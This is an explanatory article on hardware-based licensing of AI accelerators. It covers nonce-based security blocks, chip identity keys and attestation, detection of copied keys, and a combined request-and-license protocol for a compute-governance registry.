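Each security block does a small job that the chip cannot work without. In Petrie's simplest example, the block sits where a data path splits in two and sends each packet left or right depending on the first bit of its address. Other blocks might perform additions. A block without a license stops working, and a fault in any part of the chip spoils the overall computation.

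One block goes through these steps:

1. The chip powers on. The block's allowance starts at zero, so the block does nothing yet.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output flips back and forth with slightly irregular timing.
3. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the owner, who forwards them to the authority.
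4. If the authority approves the request, it signs one license for each nonce.
5. The controller delivers each license to the block that generated the nonce.
6. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its circuitry, and compares the nonce in the license with its own. If both checks succeed, it discards the nonce and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
7. The block subtracts one for each operation. At zero it stops until another license arrives.

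The block's security doesn't depend on anything outside it, including the controller. If the controller delivers a license to the wrong block, that block rejects it, so a faulty or hostile controller can keep the chip idle but cannot unlock it. The controller can therefore be an ordinary component, such as one of the small general-purpose processors that Nvidia's chips already contain. It must run before any license arrives, so its own circuits can't depend on a locked block.

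Security usually favors the attacker, who needs to find only one weak point. Petrie argues that thousands of independent blocks reverse this, because an attacker has to defeat all or most of them without damaging the logic around them. He wants the design to withstand a secret project with a billion dollars that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. For that, every route through the chip must pass through several blocks, or an owner could arrange a workload to avoid them. Ansari agrees that redundancy is the design's strength, but thinks its weakness is that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

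### How much of the chip the blocks would take up

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nearly all of them are for the signature check, for which he allows about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each. The ring oscillator adds about 70. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would account for 0.5 percent of them, and 1,000 blocks for 0.05 percent. He assumes that the blocks would take up about the same share of the chip's area.

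These are design estimates, and no chip with security blocks is publicly known. Work on the idea continues. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *James Petrie* lists hardware-level off-switches among his current projects at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology.

The 9,000-gate figure comes from Wenger and Hutter (2011), *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes a processor with the area of 8,958 simple gates. The processor is slow, needing 285,000 clock cycles for the main operation in elliptic-curve cryptography, and checking a signature takes about two such operations. Even at 100 kHz, the clock speed for which the paper reports power consumption, the check would take about six seconds, which hardly matters for a license that lasts hours or days.

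The key size is a more serious limitation. The processor uses a 163-bit curve, which the best known methods can break in about 2^81 steps, while current US federal standards require a strength of at least 2^112. A stronger curve would need more memory and probably more circuitry, but even if each block were three times as large, 10,000 of them would use only 1.5 percent of the H100's transistors. The curve should have a wide safety margin because nobody could change a key in the circuitry of chips already sold, even if someone stole the authority's private key.

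### Why the license fails on every other block

Suppose block 7 on chip 41 generates the nonce 583920, and block 8 generates 117046. The authority signs a license that reads, in full, "nonce 583920, 10^14 operations". If the owner sends it to block 8, the block rejects it because the nonce doesn't match, even though the signature is valid. Every block on chip 42 rejects it for the same reason.

The license works on only one block, even though it doesn't specify a chip or block, because only block 7 currently holds the number 583920. Once block 7 has used the license, it discards that number, and the license no longer works anywhere.

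The owner can read the nonce freely, but it should be unpredictable as well as unique. If an owner knew which nonces a block would generate next year, they could request licenses for them now and save them, and the authority could no longer stop that block by refusing to renew.

### How likely two blocks are to generate the same nonce

Petrie's sample fleet has a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licenses a day. Over five years, that comes to about 3.65 × 10^12 licenses, and any two of their nonces might coincide. Among n licenses there are about n²/2 pairs, and with b random bits each pair matches with probability 1/2^b, so:

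```
expected matching pairs ≈ n² / 2^(b+1)
```

With 3.65 × 10^12 licenses there are about 6.7 × 10^24 pairs. The table shows what follows for different amounts of randomness.

| Random bits | Chance that a new nonce matches an earlier license | Expected matching pairs in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 1.1 × 10^-26 | 2 × 10^-14 |
| 96 | 4.6 × 10^-17 | 0.00008 |
| 80 | 3.0 × 10^-12 | 5.5 |
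| 64 | 2.0 × 10^-7 | 360,000 |

When the expected number of pairs is far below one, it also approximates the probability of any match at all.

A 128-bit nonce can contain less than 128 bits of randomness. If a flawed generator produced only 2^64 different 128-bit values, all equally likely, the expected number of matching pairs across the fleet would be the 360,000 in the last row.

Each of those matches would unlock only one block, not the whole chip, and the owner would need a copy of the matching license, which might be in another company's files. An owner could restart a chip repeatedly to generate new nonces, but each restart also resets every allowance to zero, so to unlock the whole chip, hundreds of blocks would have to generate matching numbers during the same start-up. With 64 random bits, each block's chance of doing so is one in five million.

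If a flaw made every block produce the same sequence of numbers after each power-on, an owner could save one set of licenses and reload it at every start. Other chips with the same sequence would also accept those licenses.

### Blocks that work without random numbers or signatures

Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, so that one unexpected weakness doesn't unlock everything. He sketches three alternatives to the main design, and each binds the license to its chip in a different way.

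A block could form its nonces from a permanent ID and a count of the licenses it has used. For example, block 7 on chip 41 might produce 41-7-12 and then 41-7-13. The ID prevents a license from working on other blocks, and the counter prevents it from being reused. At two licenses a day, the rate used in the collision estimate, the block would need 3,650 antifuse bits to last five years, while 2,000 are enough for one license a day.

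This version is similar to the firmware design's use of a device ID and license number. Anyone who knows the ID and the count can work out the next nonce, so the authority could write licenses without waiting for a request, and an owner could ask for several in advance. The firmware accepts any higher number, but this version requires an exact match, so the owner can't skip a license and gaps in the numbering can't waste fuses.

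Blocks that share a 256-bit secret key with the authority still generate random nonces, but the authority authenticates each license with AES-256, a standard encryption method, instead of a public-key signature. If each block has its own key, a license is tied to both the nonce and the key, so another block would reject it even if its nonce matched.

Petrie bases his estimate of this block's size on an AES circuit of 20 square micrometers, made with a 40-nanometer process. That figure must be a mistake, because a single simple gate takes up more than half a square micrometer on such a process, and an AES circuit needs well over a thousand gates. His conclusion that tens of thousands of these blocks would use less than 1 percent of a modern chip may still be right, but it needs a new calculation.

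**Secret bits without cryptography.** The third alternative is a block that stores 10,000 secret bits. The nonce selects 50 positions, and the license must contain the bits stored there. The license fails on other blocks because they store different bits, and it can't be reused on the same block because the next nonce selects different positions.

Petrie would renew these blocks monthly rather than daily to slow the leak of the secret. His budget of about 100 licenses assumes that the chip rarely restarts. A chip that restarted every week would need about 260 licenses over five years and would leak its secret much sooner.

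### What a nonce does not reveal about its source

In the main design, the blocks on all chips can have identical circuits and the same public key, so nothing in the exchange identifies the chip. An owner could therefore submit nonces from chip 42 and claim they came from chip 41.

The two kinds of block that hold their own secrets resist this deception. The authority must use chip 41's secrets to write a license for chip 41, and that license fails on chip 42 even if it contains chip 42's nonces. On a chip that combined several kinds of block, a misattributed request would therefore unlock the public-key blocks but not the blocks with secrets. Petrie proposes combining them to protect against unknown weaknesses, but doing so would also have this benefit.

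Blocks that use a permanent ID and a counter also resist misattribution, as long as the authority checks that each ID belongs to the chip the owner named. For a chip with only the main kind of block, the authority needs separate proof of where the nonces came from, such as a signature made with the chip's device identity key.

### Nonces and device IDs in daily operation

The two ways of binding a license require different things of the chip's owner. The table compares the firmware design, which uses a device ID and an increasing license number, to the main security-block design.

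| | Device ID and license number | Random nonce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage on the chip | A permanent ID, and a counter that keeps its value without power | The current nonce and the allowance, neither of which has to survive a power-off |
| Contact with the authority | The owner sends the ID once, and the authority can issue many licenses in advance | A new request for every round of licenses |
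| Isolated data centers | Licenses go in on a storage device, and no further data need come out | Nonces must come out before each round of licenses can go in |
| Restarts | The remaining allowance is lost, and a saved license restarts the chip | The remaining allowance and any unanswered nonce are lost, and the chip stays idle until new licenses arrive |
| Stockpiling | The owner can save files for later use | Saved files are useless, but a running chip might build up a large allowance |

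The nonce design disrupts a lawful owner most when chips restart. After a power failure, a data center with saved licenses could resume work at once. Under the nonce design, every block on every chip would first need a new license from the authority. If the authority's servers or the connection to them were also down, the whole site would sit idle. A restart also wastes any licenses on their way to the chip, because the blocks that requested them no longer hold the matching nonces.

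Petrie suggests satellite links or physically transporting storage devices for emergencies, along with licenses that last for days. His collision estimate uses two licenses a day, which would each last about 12 hours unless he meant to allow for restarts. Longer licenses would give owners more time to restore a broken connection, but they wouldn't help a chip that loses its allowance in a power failure.

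The need for fresh replies also gives the authority firmer control, because the owner can't request a license for a number that the block hasn't generated yet. In the firmware design, an owner with ten saved weekly licenses could keep a chip running for ten weeks after the authority refused to issue more. Petrie proposed countering this by issuing new licenses only after the chip provided signed evidence that it had used its old ones.

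One remaining way to stockpile is to load a license, immediately request another, and repeat until the allowance would last for months. This works because each license adds to the block's allowance. Restarting the chip would erase the allowance, but a careful owner might avoid restarts. Building a maximum allowance into each block would prevent this. The authority could also limit how often it issued licenses for each chip, but only if it knew which chip had generated each nonce.

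Each round of requests also adds data to transfer. Petrie estimates that a chip must export roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces, which corresponds to about 600 blocks at one 16-byte nonce per block. A chip with 1,000 blocks would export 16 kilobytes, and one with 10,000 blocks would export 160 kilobytes. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each and went through two rounds a day, the authority would have to sign two billion licenses daily, or about 23,000 per second.

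The volume of data is small for an ordinary network, but sending it out is a problem for isolated data centers, which cut outside connections to keep secrets such as a trained AI model's files from leaking. Petrie acknowledges that the nonces may raise concerns about hidden data transfers. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a guard inspecting the outgoing file can't tell whether a compromised controller has put something else in it. With 10 kilobytes per chip and two rounds a day, a site with 10,000 chips would export 200 megabytes daily. A one-terabyte model would take almost 14 years to leave at that rate, but passwords or encryption keys could leave on the first day.

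Counter-based nonces would reduce this risk. An inspector who knew the block IDs and the expected counts could check every outgoing nonce, or the authority could compute the nonces itself, so none would need to leave the site.

### Apple's software updates combine both

Apple already uses signed authorizations that contain a chip identifier and a nonce, although they control software updates rather than computation. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, a device about to install a new operating system sends the company's authorization server cryptographic fingerprints of the software components, a random nonce, and its Exclusive Chip Identification (ECID). Apple's glossary describes the ECID as a 64-bit identifier that is unique to each processor and that the company doesn't consider secret.

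The server compares the fingerprints with those of the versions it currently permits. If they match, it adds the ECID and signs the result. At startup, the device checks that the signature comes from Apple and covers both the software being loaded and the device's ECID.

The identifier and the nonce prevent different kinds of misuse. Apple includes the ECID so that nobody can copy an old system version and its authorization from one device to another. The nonce helps prevent an attacker from saving the server's reply and using it later. Without it, someone could keep an authorization for today's version and reinstall that version on the same device after Apple stopped approving it because of a security flaw.

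The drawback, as with random nonces in compute licensing, is that the device must contact the authority. Every device with an Apple-designed chip must connect to Apple's servers for an update, even if it gets the software itself from a nearby computer.

The example shows that such checks can work on a very large number of devices, but compute licensing would require more of the authority. A phone that can't get an authorization keeps running its current software. Apple's server decides which versions to approve, and the page describes no check on who owns a device or where it is. A compute authority would have to refuse particular chips, which would then stop working.

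*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same combination for AI chips. The chip has a built-in radio and regularly exchanges messages with a verifier through a nearby base station. If the chip's reply passes all the checks, including one on its delay, the verifier signs a short lease that allows the chip to compute. The lease contains the chip's identity, an expiry time and the exchange's sequence number. Because this number keeps increasing, the chip doesn't need a random number generator to protect against replay. The identity ties the lease to one device, as the ECID does.

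Rajaraman and colleagues' results also suggest that a failed renewal should pause a chip rather than permanently disable it. An earlier scheme erased the chip's key after one failed check. When they applied that rule to simulated message delays, it permanently disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 exchanges. With leases, a failed check only paused a chip, and no honest chip missed more than one exchange in a row. However, they only calculated the effect of leases on those simulated delays and did not implement them. In Petrie's design, a late license similarly delays a security block's work, but the block can still accept the next license.

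To add a device ID to the main security-block design, each block would need its own permanent copy of the chip's ID to compare with the one in the license. A block couldn't rely on a copy stored elsewhere on the chip, because the design treats signals from outside the block as untrusted. The public key couldn't identify the chip either, because it is the same on every chip made from one set of masks. A 64-bit ID stored in 1,000 blocks would require 64,000 antifuses per chip, far fewer than the two million needed for the same number of counter-based blocks. The chipmaker would also have to write the correct ID into every block before the chip left the factory.

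## How a chip proves which chip it is

Someone must be able to tell one physical chip from millions of others of the same model, whether a license names a device ID or contains a nonce. People can identify a chip by a label on the outside, a serial number that software reads from it, or a device identity key.

### Labels, serial numbers and keys

A label is a sticker or engraving on the accelerator or its server. Warehouse staff use it to match equipment with invoices, but it does not prove a chip's identity, because someone could have put the wrong label on it.

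In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers with restricted AI chips to China. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarizes the indictment, which alleges that the defendants staged thousands of nonworking replica servers for inspection after the real ones had left for China. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

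These are allegations. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three men pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and that Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that the company's co-founder had pleaded not guilty, with a trial set for November 2, and that the third man was a fugitive.

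In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) advise inspectors to check the stickers for tampering and to confirm that the equipment works. The second check would rule out an empty replica, but not a working server with the wrong sticker.

Using software to read the serial number instead would not reliably identify the chip. Software usually gets this number from the driver, so a dishonest owner could supply any number on the inspector's list. Even an accurate reading is of little use to a remote inspector, because anyone who has seen a serial number can repeat it.

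A device identity key avoids this problem. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the matching public key. Each check uses a new number, so a recorded answer won't work later.

The answer still doesn't prove that the chip is in the room. A replica with a hidden network connection could forward the random number to the real server in another country and display the reply. To rule this out, the inspector would have to cut the machine's connections or measure how quickly the answer came back.

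| | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | That someone attached it | That the chip behind it is the one on the invoice, or that there is a chip at all |
| Serial number read by software | Which chip an honest owner has | Anything against an owner who controls the software |
| Device identity key | That something holding the key has just answered | Where the chip is, who owns it, or that no copy of the key exists |

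### A key and a certificate from the factory

A chip's identity begins with a secret random number. The factory can generate it on its own equipment and write it into the chip, or the chip can generate it internally, in which case no one else needs to have it. Either way, the secret usually ends up in fuses that only the chip's security circuits can read. According to NVIDIA, each GPU in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has its own private key in such fuses.

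Anybody can create a key pair and claim that it belongs to an H100, so the verifier needs evidence that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. While the chip is in the factory, the maker reads out its public key and vouches for it by signing a short file called a certificate. The key used to sign that certificate has its own certificate, signed with a higher-level company key. This chain of certificates ends at a root key whose public half the verifier already knows and trusts.

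The certificate isn't secret, and a smuggler who copies it without the private key gains nothing. NVIDIA's glossary lists a public web service, NVIDIA Device Identity Services, that provides the certificates the company uses for attestation.

The factory step deserves as much protection as the chip. If a corrupt employee got the maker to certify a key generated on a laptop, the laptop could pass every later check as a genuine accelerator. Comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips that left the production line would help expose this.

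### Checking an NVIDIA GPU from a distance

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and firmware, which a remote party can check. NVIDIA offers it on Hopper and the newer Blackwell generation as part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. The verifier is therefore usually a cloud customer who wants to confirm that a GPU is genuine before sending it valuable data. A licensing authority would use the same exchange to identify the chip requesting a license.

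A user's outline of the Hopper process on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, agrees on the main steps with an account by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA:

1. The verifier generates a random number, the challenge. (NVIDIA calls it a nonce. In the licensing designs, the chip generates the nonce, while here the verifier does.)
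2. Software on the server gives the challenge to the GPU's driver, which passes it to a processor inside the GPU.
3. The GPU returns measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs them together with the challenge.
4. The driver hands over the signed report and the GPU's certificate chain.
5. The verifier follows the chain to NVIDIA's root key, checks the report's signature with the GPU's public key, and confirms that the report contains the right challenge.
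6. The verifier asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the certificates are still good.
7. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for approved versions of the driver and firmware.

Many customers leave the last three steps to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which does the checks and returns a signed token with the results.

The owner's driver handles every message in this exchange, so it can withhold or delay the report. It can't forge or alter the report without invalidating the GPU's signature. Attestation therefore solves the problem of relying on the driver for an accelerator's ID.

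The revocation check matters because the GPU's own certificate practically never expires. In a sample token published by Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service also verifies NVIDIA GPUs, the GPU's certificate chain expires in the last second of the year 9999. This is the customary date for a certificate with no intended end date. The certificates for the driver and firmware references expire in 2027. If someone copied a GPU's key, the maker would have to revoke the certificate rather than wait for it to expire.

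A cheater could try to defeat the check by replaying an old "good" answer about a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked. The query therefore contains its own random number, and NVIDIA's token reference, *GPU Claims*, lists a field that records whether the answer contained the same number. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, in which case the token contains a warning.

An authority that relied on this service would depend on NVIDIA for every decision. Intel warns that its own service returns an error and no token when NVIDIA's service is unavailable. Intel also offers a verifier that runs locally, but that verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A licensing authority could keep its own list of refused chips, and would need one to stop a smuggled GPU that NVIDIA had no reason to revoke.

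### Which GPU answered?

The token gives the GPU's model, its driver and firmware versions, and whether the measurements matched. It also records whether secure boot is on and whether the debugging features are off. An authority would care about both because an owner could use unsigned firmware or a debugging port to get around the license checks. The token doesn't identify the GPU's owner or location, and it has no fields for licenses or the amount of computation the GPU has done.

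A single field summarizes the outcome of attestation as true or false. That field alone is not enough for an authority, because every genuine GPU with approved firmware produces "true". An owner could have a smuggled H100 attested and present the result as coming from an approved one. To prevent this, the authority also needs to know that the attested GPU is the one it has on file.

The token has a field for the chip's identity, the "ueid". NVIDIA defines it only as "Universal Entity Id" and doesn't explain how it generates the number or whether the number stays the same after a firmware update. The name comes from the internet standard for such tokens, which requires the identifier to be globally unique and permanent. In Intel's sample, two GPUs in one server have different 48-digit values, which is some evidence that the values are unique, but one sample can't show that a GPU keeps its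 value for years. The oldest of NVIDIA's three token formats had a separate field for a GPU's "UUID", which the two later formats omit.

The certificates provide firmer evidence. According to a privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the attestation service, the company collects "the device's unique identity and device certificates that uniquely identify your GPU". So a verifier that receives the certificate chain can recognize the same GPU again. An authority would do best to record the public key from the GPU's permanent certificate and treat the ueid as a convenient index. If the two ever disagreed, the key would take precedence because the signature depends on it.

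One request can cover up to eight GPUs, and the two shown in Intel's sample signed the same challenge. The challenge proves only that the replies are recent, so the GPUs have to be told apart by their keys. If one of seven working GPUs could also answer with an eighth GPU's key, the token would show eight working GPUs.

This already works on GPUs on sale today, but licensing would need some changes. Intel's client software for the C language requires the owner to have turned on confidential computing, which many owners have no reason to do. The GPU signs measurements and a challenge from outside, but a license request would have to include the GPU's own nonce or its license count. NVIDIA would have to add this to the firmware, or the authority would have to find another way to link the nonce or count to the GPU's signature.

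### Open building blocks

Chipmakers can base identity schemes on existing open standards. NVIDIA's glossary for its data center systems lists two, DICE and SPDM, and an open chip design implements both.

**DICE** (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a way to derive keys from a device secret and the device's firmware. When the chip starts, a small fixed circuit reads the secret, computes a fingerprint of the first piece of firmware, and combines the two:

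```
combined secret = H(device secret, fingerprint of firmware)
key pair        = derived from the combined secret
```

H is a one-way function, so the result doesn't reveal the device secret. The circuit then blocks access to the device secret until the next restart, and the firmware receives only the combined secret. If an owner loads altered firmware, its fingerprint changes and the chip derives a different key, one the maker never signed a certificate for. The altered firmware can't recover the old key because it can't read the device secret.

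On its own, this would give the chip a new identity with every legitimate update. Designs therefore use a permanent key, which doesn't depend on replaceable firmware, to certify a second key that does. The authority recognizes chip 41 by the permanent key and learns which firmware is running from the second key's certificate. NVIDIA's tokens contain a field that records whether the firmware fingerprint in the GPU's certificate matches the one in its report.

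**SPDM** (Security Protocols and Data Models) is a standard that defines messages for requesting a device's certificates, challenging it to prove that it holds the private key, and requesting signed measurements. In the forum user's outline, the Hopper driver uses an SPDM function to get the GPU's signed measurements. The standard doesn't cover how the factory made the key, so a device with a badly chosen key can still fully comply.

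**Caliptra** is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip whose correct behavior everything else depends on. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it, and chipmakers can build it into their own processors. It stores the seed of the device secret in fuses in scrambled form and creates layered keys as DICE does. It also lets the owner add randomness after delivery and derives a second identity partly from that randomness, so someone who stole the factory's secrets couldn't work it out.

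This feature protects an honest owner from a careless factory. It protects a licensing authority less, because the authority must also guard against dishonest owners. An owner who had the factory secret for chip 41 could present a second identity they had made themselves, and chip 41's permanent key would certify it. The authority could still catch this if it had recorded the chip's original second identity on the first day.

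Outsiders can inspect Caliptra's design, which is an advantage for a regime run by several states. They would still need evidence that a factory had built what the published files describe.

**Physical unclonable functions** derive the secret from tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique. When a block of memory receives power, for example, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on small differences between its transistors, and most cells settle the same way every time. The chip can compute a key from the resulting pattern. Because some cells are unstable, the chip also stores correction data so that it can compute the same key each time it starts.

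One advantage is that the key isn't stored in fuses while the power is off. However, "unclonable" describes only the irregular structure, which nobody can manufacture to order. The key derived from it is an ordinary number, and a copy of it works anywhere. The maker also has to certify the public key in the factory, so the method still depends on trustworthy production.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that hardware security features like these take years to develop. Buyers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

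### How two chips get the same identity

A certificate doesn't guarantee that a chip's key is unique. The maker signs whatever public key the chip produces, so if two chips produce the same key, both receive valid certificates for it.

Weak randomness at key creation is the best documented cause. *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, 2012) surveyed keys on the public internet and found that about 5.6 percent of the 12.8 million machines using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, shared a key with another machine in a way that appeared unsafe. Most of these had a default key that the manufacturer had installed in every unit. Others had generated their keys at first start, before collecting enough randomness, and so independently produced the same keys.

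An RSA key, the most common kind at the time, could also be broken if it shared just one prime with another device's key. The public part of an RSA key is the product of two large secret primes. A product hundreds of digits long can be hard to factor, but finding a common factor of two such numbers is easy. For example, if one device publishes 77 and another publishes 91, the common factor is 7, and division gives the other factors, 11 and 13. Many devices had picked the same first prime and a different second one, and Heninger and colleagues were able to compute the private keys of 0.5 percent of the TLS machines from the public keys alone.

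The vulnerable devices were mostly routers, firewalls and similar equipment, and the findings are now old. No such survey of AI accelerators is publicly known. But accelerators may also generate their keys early, on a production line where thousands of identical chips go through identical steps.

By the same arithmetic as for nonces, a million keys made from only 32 bits of real randomness would include about 116 matching pairs. With 64 bits, the chance of even one matching pair would be about 3 in 100 million. A properly made key has far more randomness than that, so any duplicate points to a fault. The maker can check for duplicates before the chips leave the factory by sorting the list of public keys, which takes a few minutes for a million keys.

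Some manufacturers deliberately put the same key in many devices. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group behind hardware sign-in devices, advises manufacturers to use the same attestation key in at least 100,000 devices so that websites can't use it to track individual users. The key still proves that a device is a genuine example of its model, which is enough for sign-in. A shared key wouldn't work for a compute license tied to one chip, because the licensing authority could tell only that a request came from one of the chips sharing that key.

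Leaked factory records are harder to notice, because the keys themselves are sound. In 2011, intruders stole data about SecurID tokens, small devices that generate login codes, from their maker, RSA Security. RSA kept a copy of the secret in each token, and after the theft it offered customers replacements. An accelerator maker can't easily replace the fuses that hold a chip's secret. Having each chip generate its own secret is safer, because the factory then records only public keys and has no secrets to leak.

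Finally, someone might copy the key from a finished chip. Firmware flaws might expose it, or a well-equipped attacker with enough time might extract it physically. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical extraction.

### Noticing a copy

The authority can look for behavior that a single chip couldn't produce. Suppose chip 41's signed reports include a running total of its work, and the total reads 900 on Monday, 950 on Tuesday and 910 on Wednesday. A running total can't fall, so two devices must be reporting under one identity.

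The number of license requests is another clue. If the authority receives three requests for week-long licenses under one chip's identity in a single week, either that chip has restarted and lost its allowance or more than one chip is computing. Signed records of restarts could help tell these apart.

Two devices that share a copied key might also answer from different places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request came from at most 1,500 kilometers away. If servers in Frankfurt and Tokyo both receive replies that fast within the same minute, two devices must hold the key, because the cities are more than 9,000 kilometers apart. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks based on response delay as highly effective for establishing where chips are, although these checks provide little information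 before a chip is installed and running.

A careful owner can avoid most of these traps by keeping the copy from contacting the authority. How well this works depends on how licenses are bound to chips. In Petrie's firmware design, a smuggled chip with chip 41's identity can run on copies of chip 41's licenses, so it never has to contact the authority.

If the chip's identity key signs the nonce, the smuggled chip needs a license for its own nonce, and its owner would have to request that license in chip 41's name. If the authority rationed licenses by chip, chip 41 would then not get one. Owners could still gain something by copying the keys of broken chips, which don't need their licenses. An authority would therefore want to be told about breakdowns and to inspect the broken chips.

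Detecting a copy doesn't undo the computation it has already done, and a trained AI model continues to exist after its maker loses the chips. The authority also can't tell from two valid signatures which chip is the original. It can refuse both, which stops the lawful chip too, or ask the owner to present chip 41 for inspection.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish enclosures that show signs of tampering from enclosures that respond to it. Evidence of tampering is enough to deter an owner who wants to stay in good standing, but not one who has decided to break the rules openly. Against that second kind of owner, they want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can get at its keys. For licensing, the equivalent worry is a state or company that copies many keys at once, expecting to finish its project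 before the authority reacts. Short licenses limit how much it can do, as long as the copies need fresh licenses.

### The privacy cost of a permanent identifier

A key that lets an authority recognize a chip also lets it keep a history of that chip. Over time, these records could reveal how many accelerators a company has, when it buys more, how heavily it uses them, and when they change owners. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would find this useful. NVIDIA's existing service already collects some of this kind of data, recording internet addresses along with GPU identities. NVIDIA promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them for running the service, security or troubleshooting.

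Engineers have found ways to limit this on personal computers. Many contain a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, with a permanent key that it shows only to a trusted intermediary. The intermediary certifies a second key, which is the only one that websites or employers see. A more complex method, direct anonymous attestation, lets the security chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. It can also give each verifier a different lasting pseudonym for the chip.

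A pseudonym would be enough to count licenses, because the authority could check that "chip X" had received only one license this week without knowing anything else about it. But compute licensing proposals are also meant to prevent the use of stolen and smuggled chips. For that, the authority has to be able to recognize a chip submitted for a license as the one that disappeared from a warehouse, which it can't do if the chip is fully anonymous.

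Secrecy also matters less for a data center accelerator than for a phone. The accelerator belongs to a company that in most cases already appears in the seller's records, and its identity reveals little about any private person. It seems reasonable for the authority to know each accelerator's permanent identity and for everyone else to see less. A cloud customer who wants to know that a GPU is genuine could receive a certificate for a temporary key, and states in an international regime could see totals without the histories of individual chips. The authority would then need to protect its own records.

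## Issuing, replacing and ending licenses for known chips

A license can contain both a device ID, which stops other chips from using it, and a nonce, which stops the owner from saving it for later. If the chip also signs its license request with its device identity key, the authority knows which chip generated the nonce before approving the request.

### A request and a license

In a combined protocol, chip 41's request and the authority's reply could look like this, with shortened numbers:

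```
request:   device ID           41
           nonce               583920
           firmware version    7
           licenses accepted   12
           signature           (made with chip 41's identity key)

license:   device ID           41
           nonce               583920
           amount              10^15 cycles
           expires             14 March, 12:00
           signature           (made with the authority's private key)
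```

The exchange has five steps:

1. Chip 41 generates the nonce and signs it together with its ID, its firmware version and the number of licenses it has accepted so far.
2. The owner sends the request to the authority.
3. The authority finds chip 41's public key in its registry and checks the signature. It also checks that the chip is in good standing, that it permits this firmware version, and that the license count agrees with its own records.
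4. The authority enters the new license in the registry, signs it and sends it back.
5. The chip checks the authority's signature, the device ID, the nonce and the expiry date. If all are correct, it discards the nonce, raises its license count by one and adds 10^15 cycles to its allowance.

Each field prevents or exposes a different failure.

| Field | What could happen without it |
| --- | --- |
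| Device ID and chip's signature, in the request | An owner could request a license for a smuggled chip in chip 41's name |
| Firmware version, in the request | The authority could license a chip whose firmware has a known flaw |
| License count, in the request | Forged licenses and copied identities would be harder to notice |
| Device ID, in the license | Another chip waiting for the same nonce could use the license |
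| Nonce, in both | Chip 41 could use the license repeatedly, or long after its issue |
| Amount, in the license | The owner could choose how much computation to add |
| Expiry, in the license | A chip that stood idle could keep its allowance for months |

The request doesn't need a date, even though an owner could hold it back for a month, because the chip stores only its latest nonce and restarting erases it. That erasure also prevents an owner from making a request with approved firmware, restarting the chip with a flawed version and then loading the license.

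Enforcing the expiry date requires a clock that the owner can't reset. Petrie and Aarne list a reliable clock and a secure random number generator among their guarantee processor's requirements. A chip that can't reliably track the date could instead measure the time since it generated the nonce.

This protocol combines published ideas, and nobody is known to have built or tested the whole. Petrie's 2024 paper describes the request with random data and suggests that chips sign reports on their firmware and license use. The authority could check these reports against public keys kept by the chipmaker. The license with a chip identity and an expiry date comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. NVIDIA's GPUs already sign attestation reports with an identity key.

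### Keeping the nonce and the key together

The chip's signature proves where the nonce came from only if the owner can't choose what the chip signs. If chip 41's signing circuit accepted a nonce from the driver, an owner could read the nonce from smuggled chip 42, pass it to chip 41, and get a genuine signature falsely showing that the nonce came from chip 41. The authority would then sign a license containing chip 41's ID and chip 42's nonce.

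Chip 42 would reject this license if it compared the device ID with its own. But the main security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design compare only the nonce, so they would accept it, and the misattributed request would succeed despite the signature. To prevent this, the protected hardware that holds the identity key must also generate the nonce, or read it over internal wiring that the owner can't reach.

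This is awkward for a chip with thousands of security blocks, because their nonces pass through a controller that Petrie deliberately treats as untrusted. A compromised controller could replace some of chip 41's nonces with chip 42's before chip 41 signed the list, so the path from the blocks to the signing circuit would need as much protection as the key. Giving every block a copy of the device ID instead would take more circuitry but let the controller remain untrusted.

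### What the registry does

Ansari compares a chip registry, which would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, to the accounting of nuclear material. He thinks a registry is feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a registry to which owners would have to report possessing, transferring and decommissioning chips.

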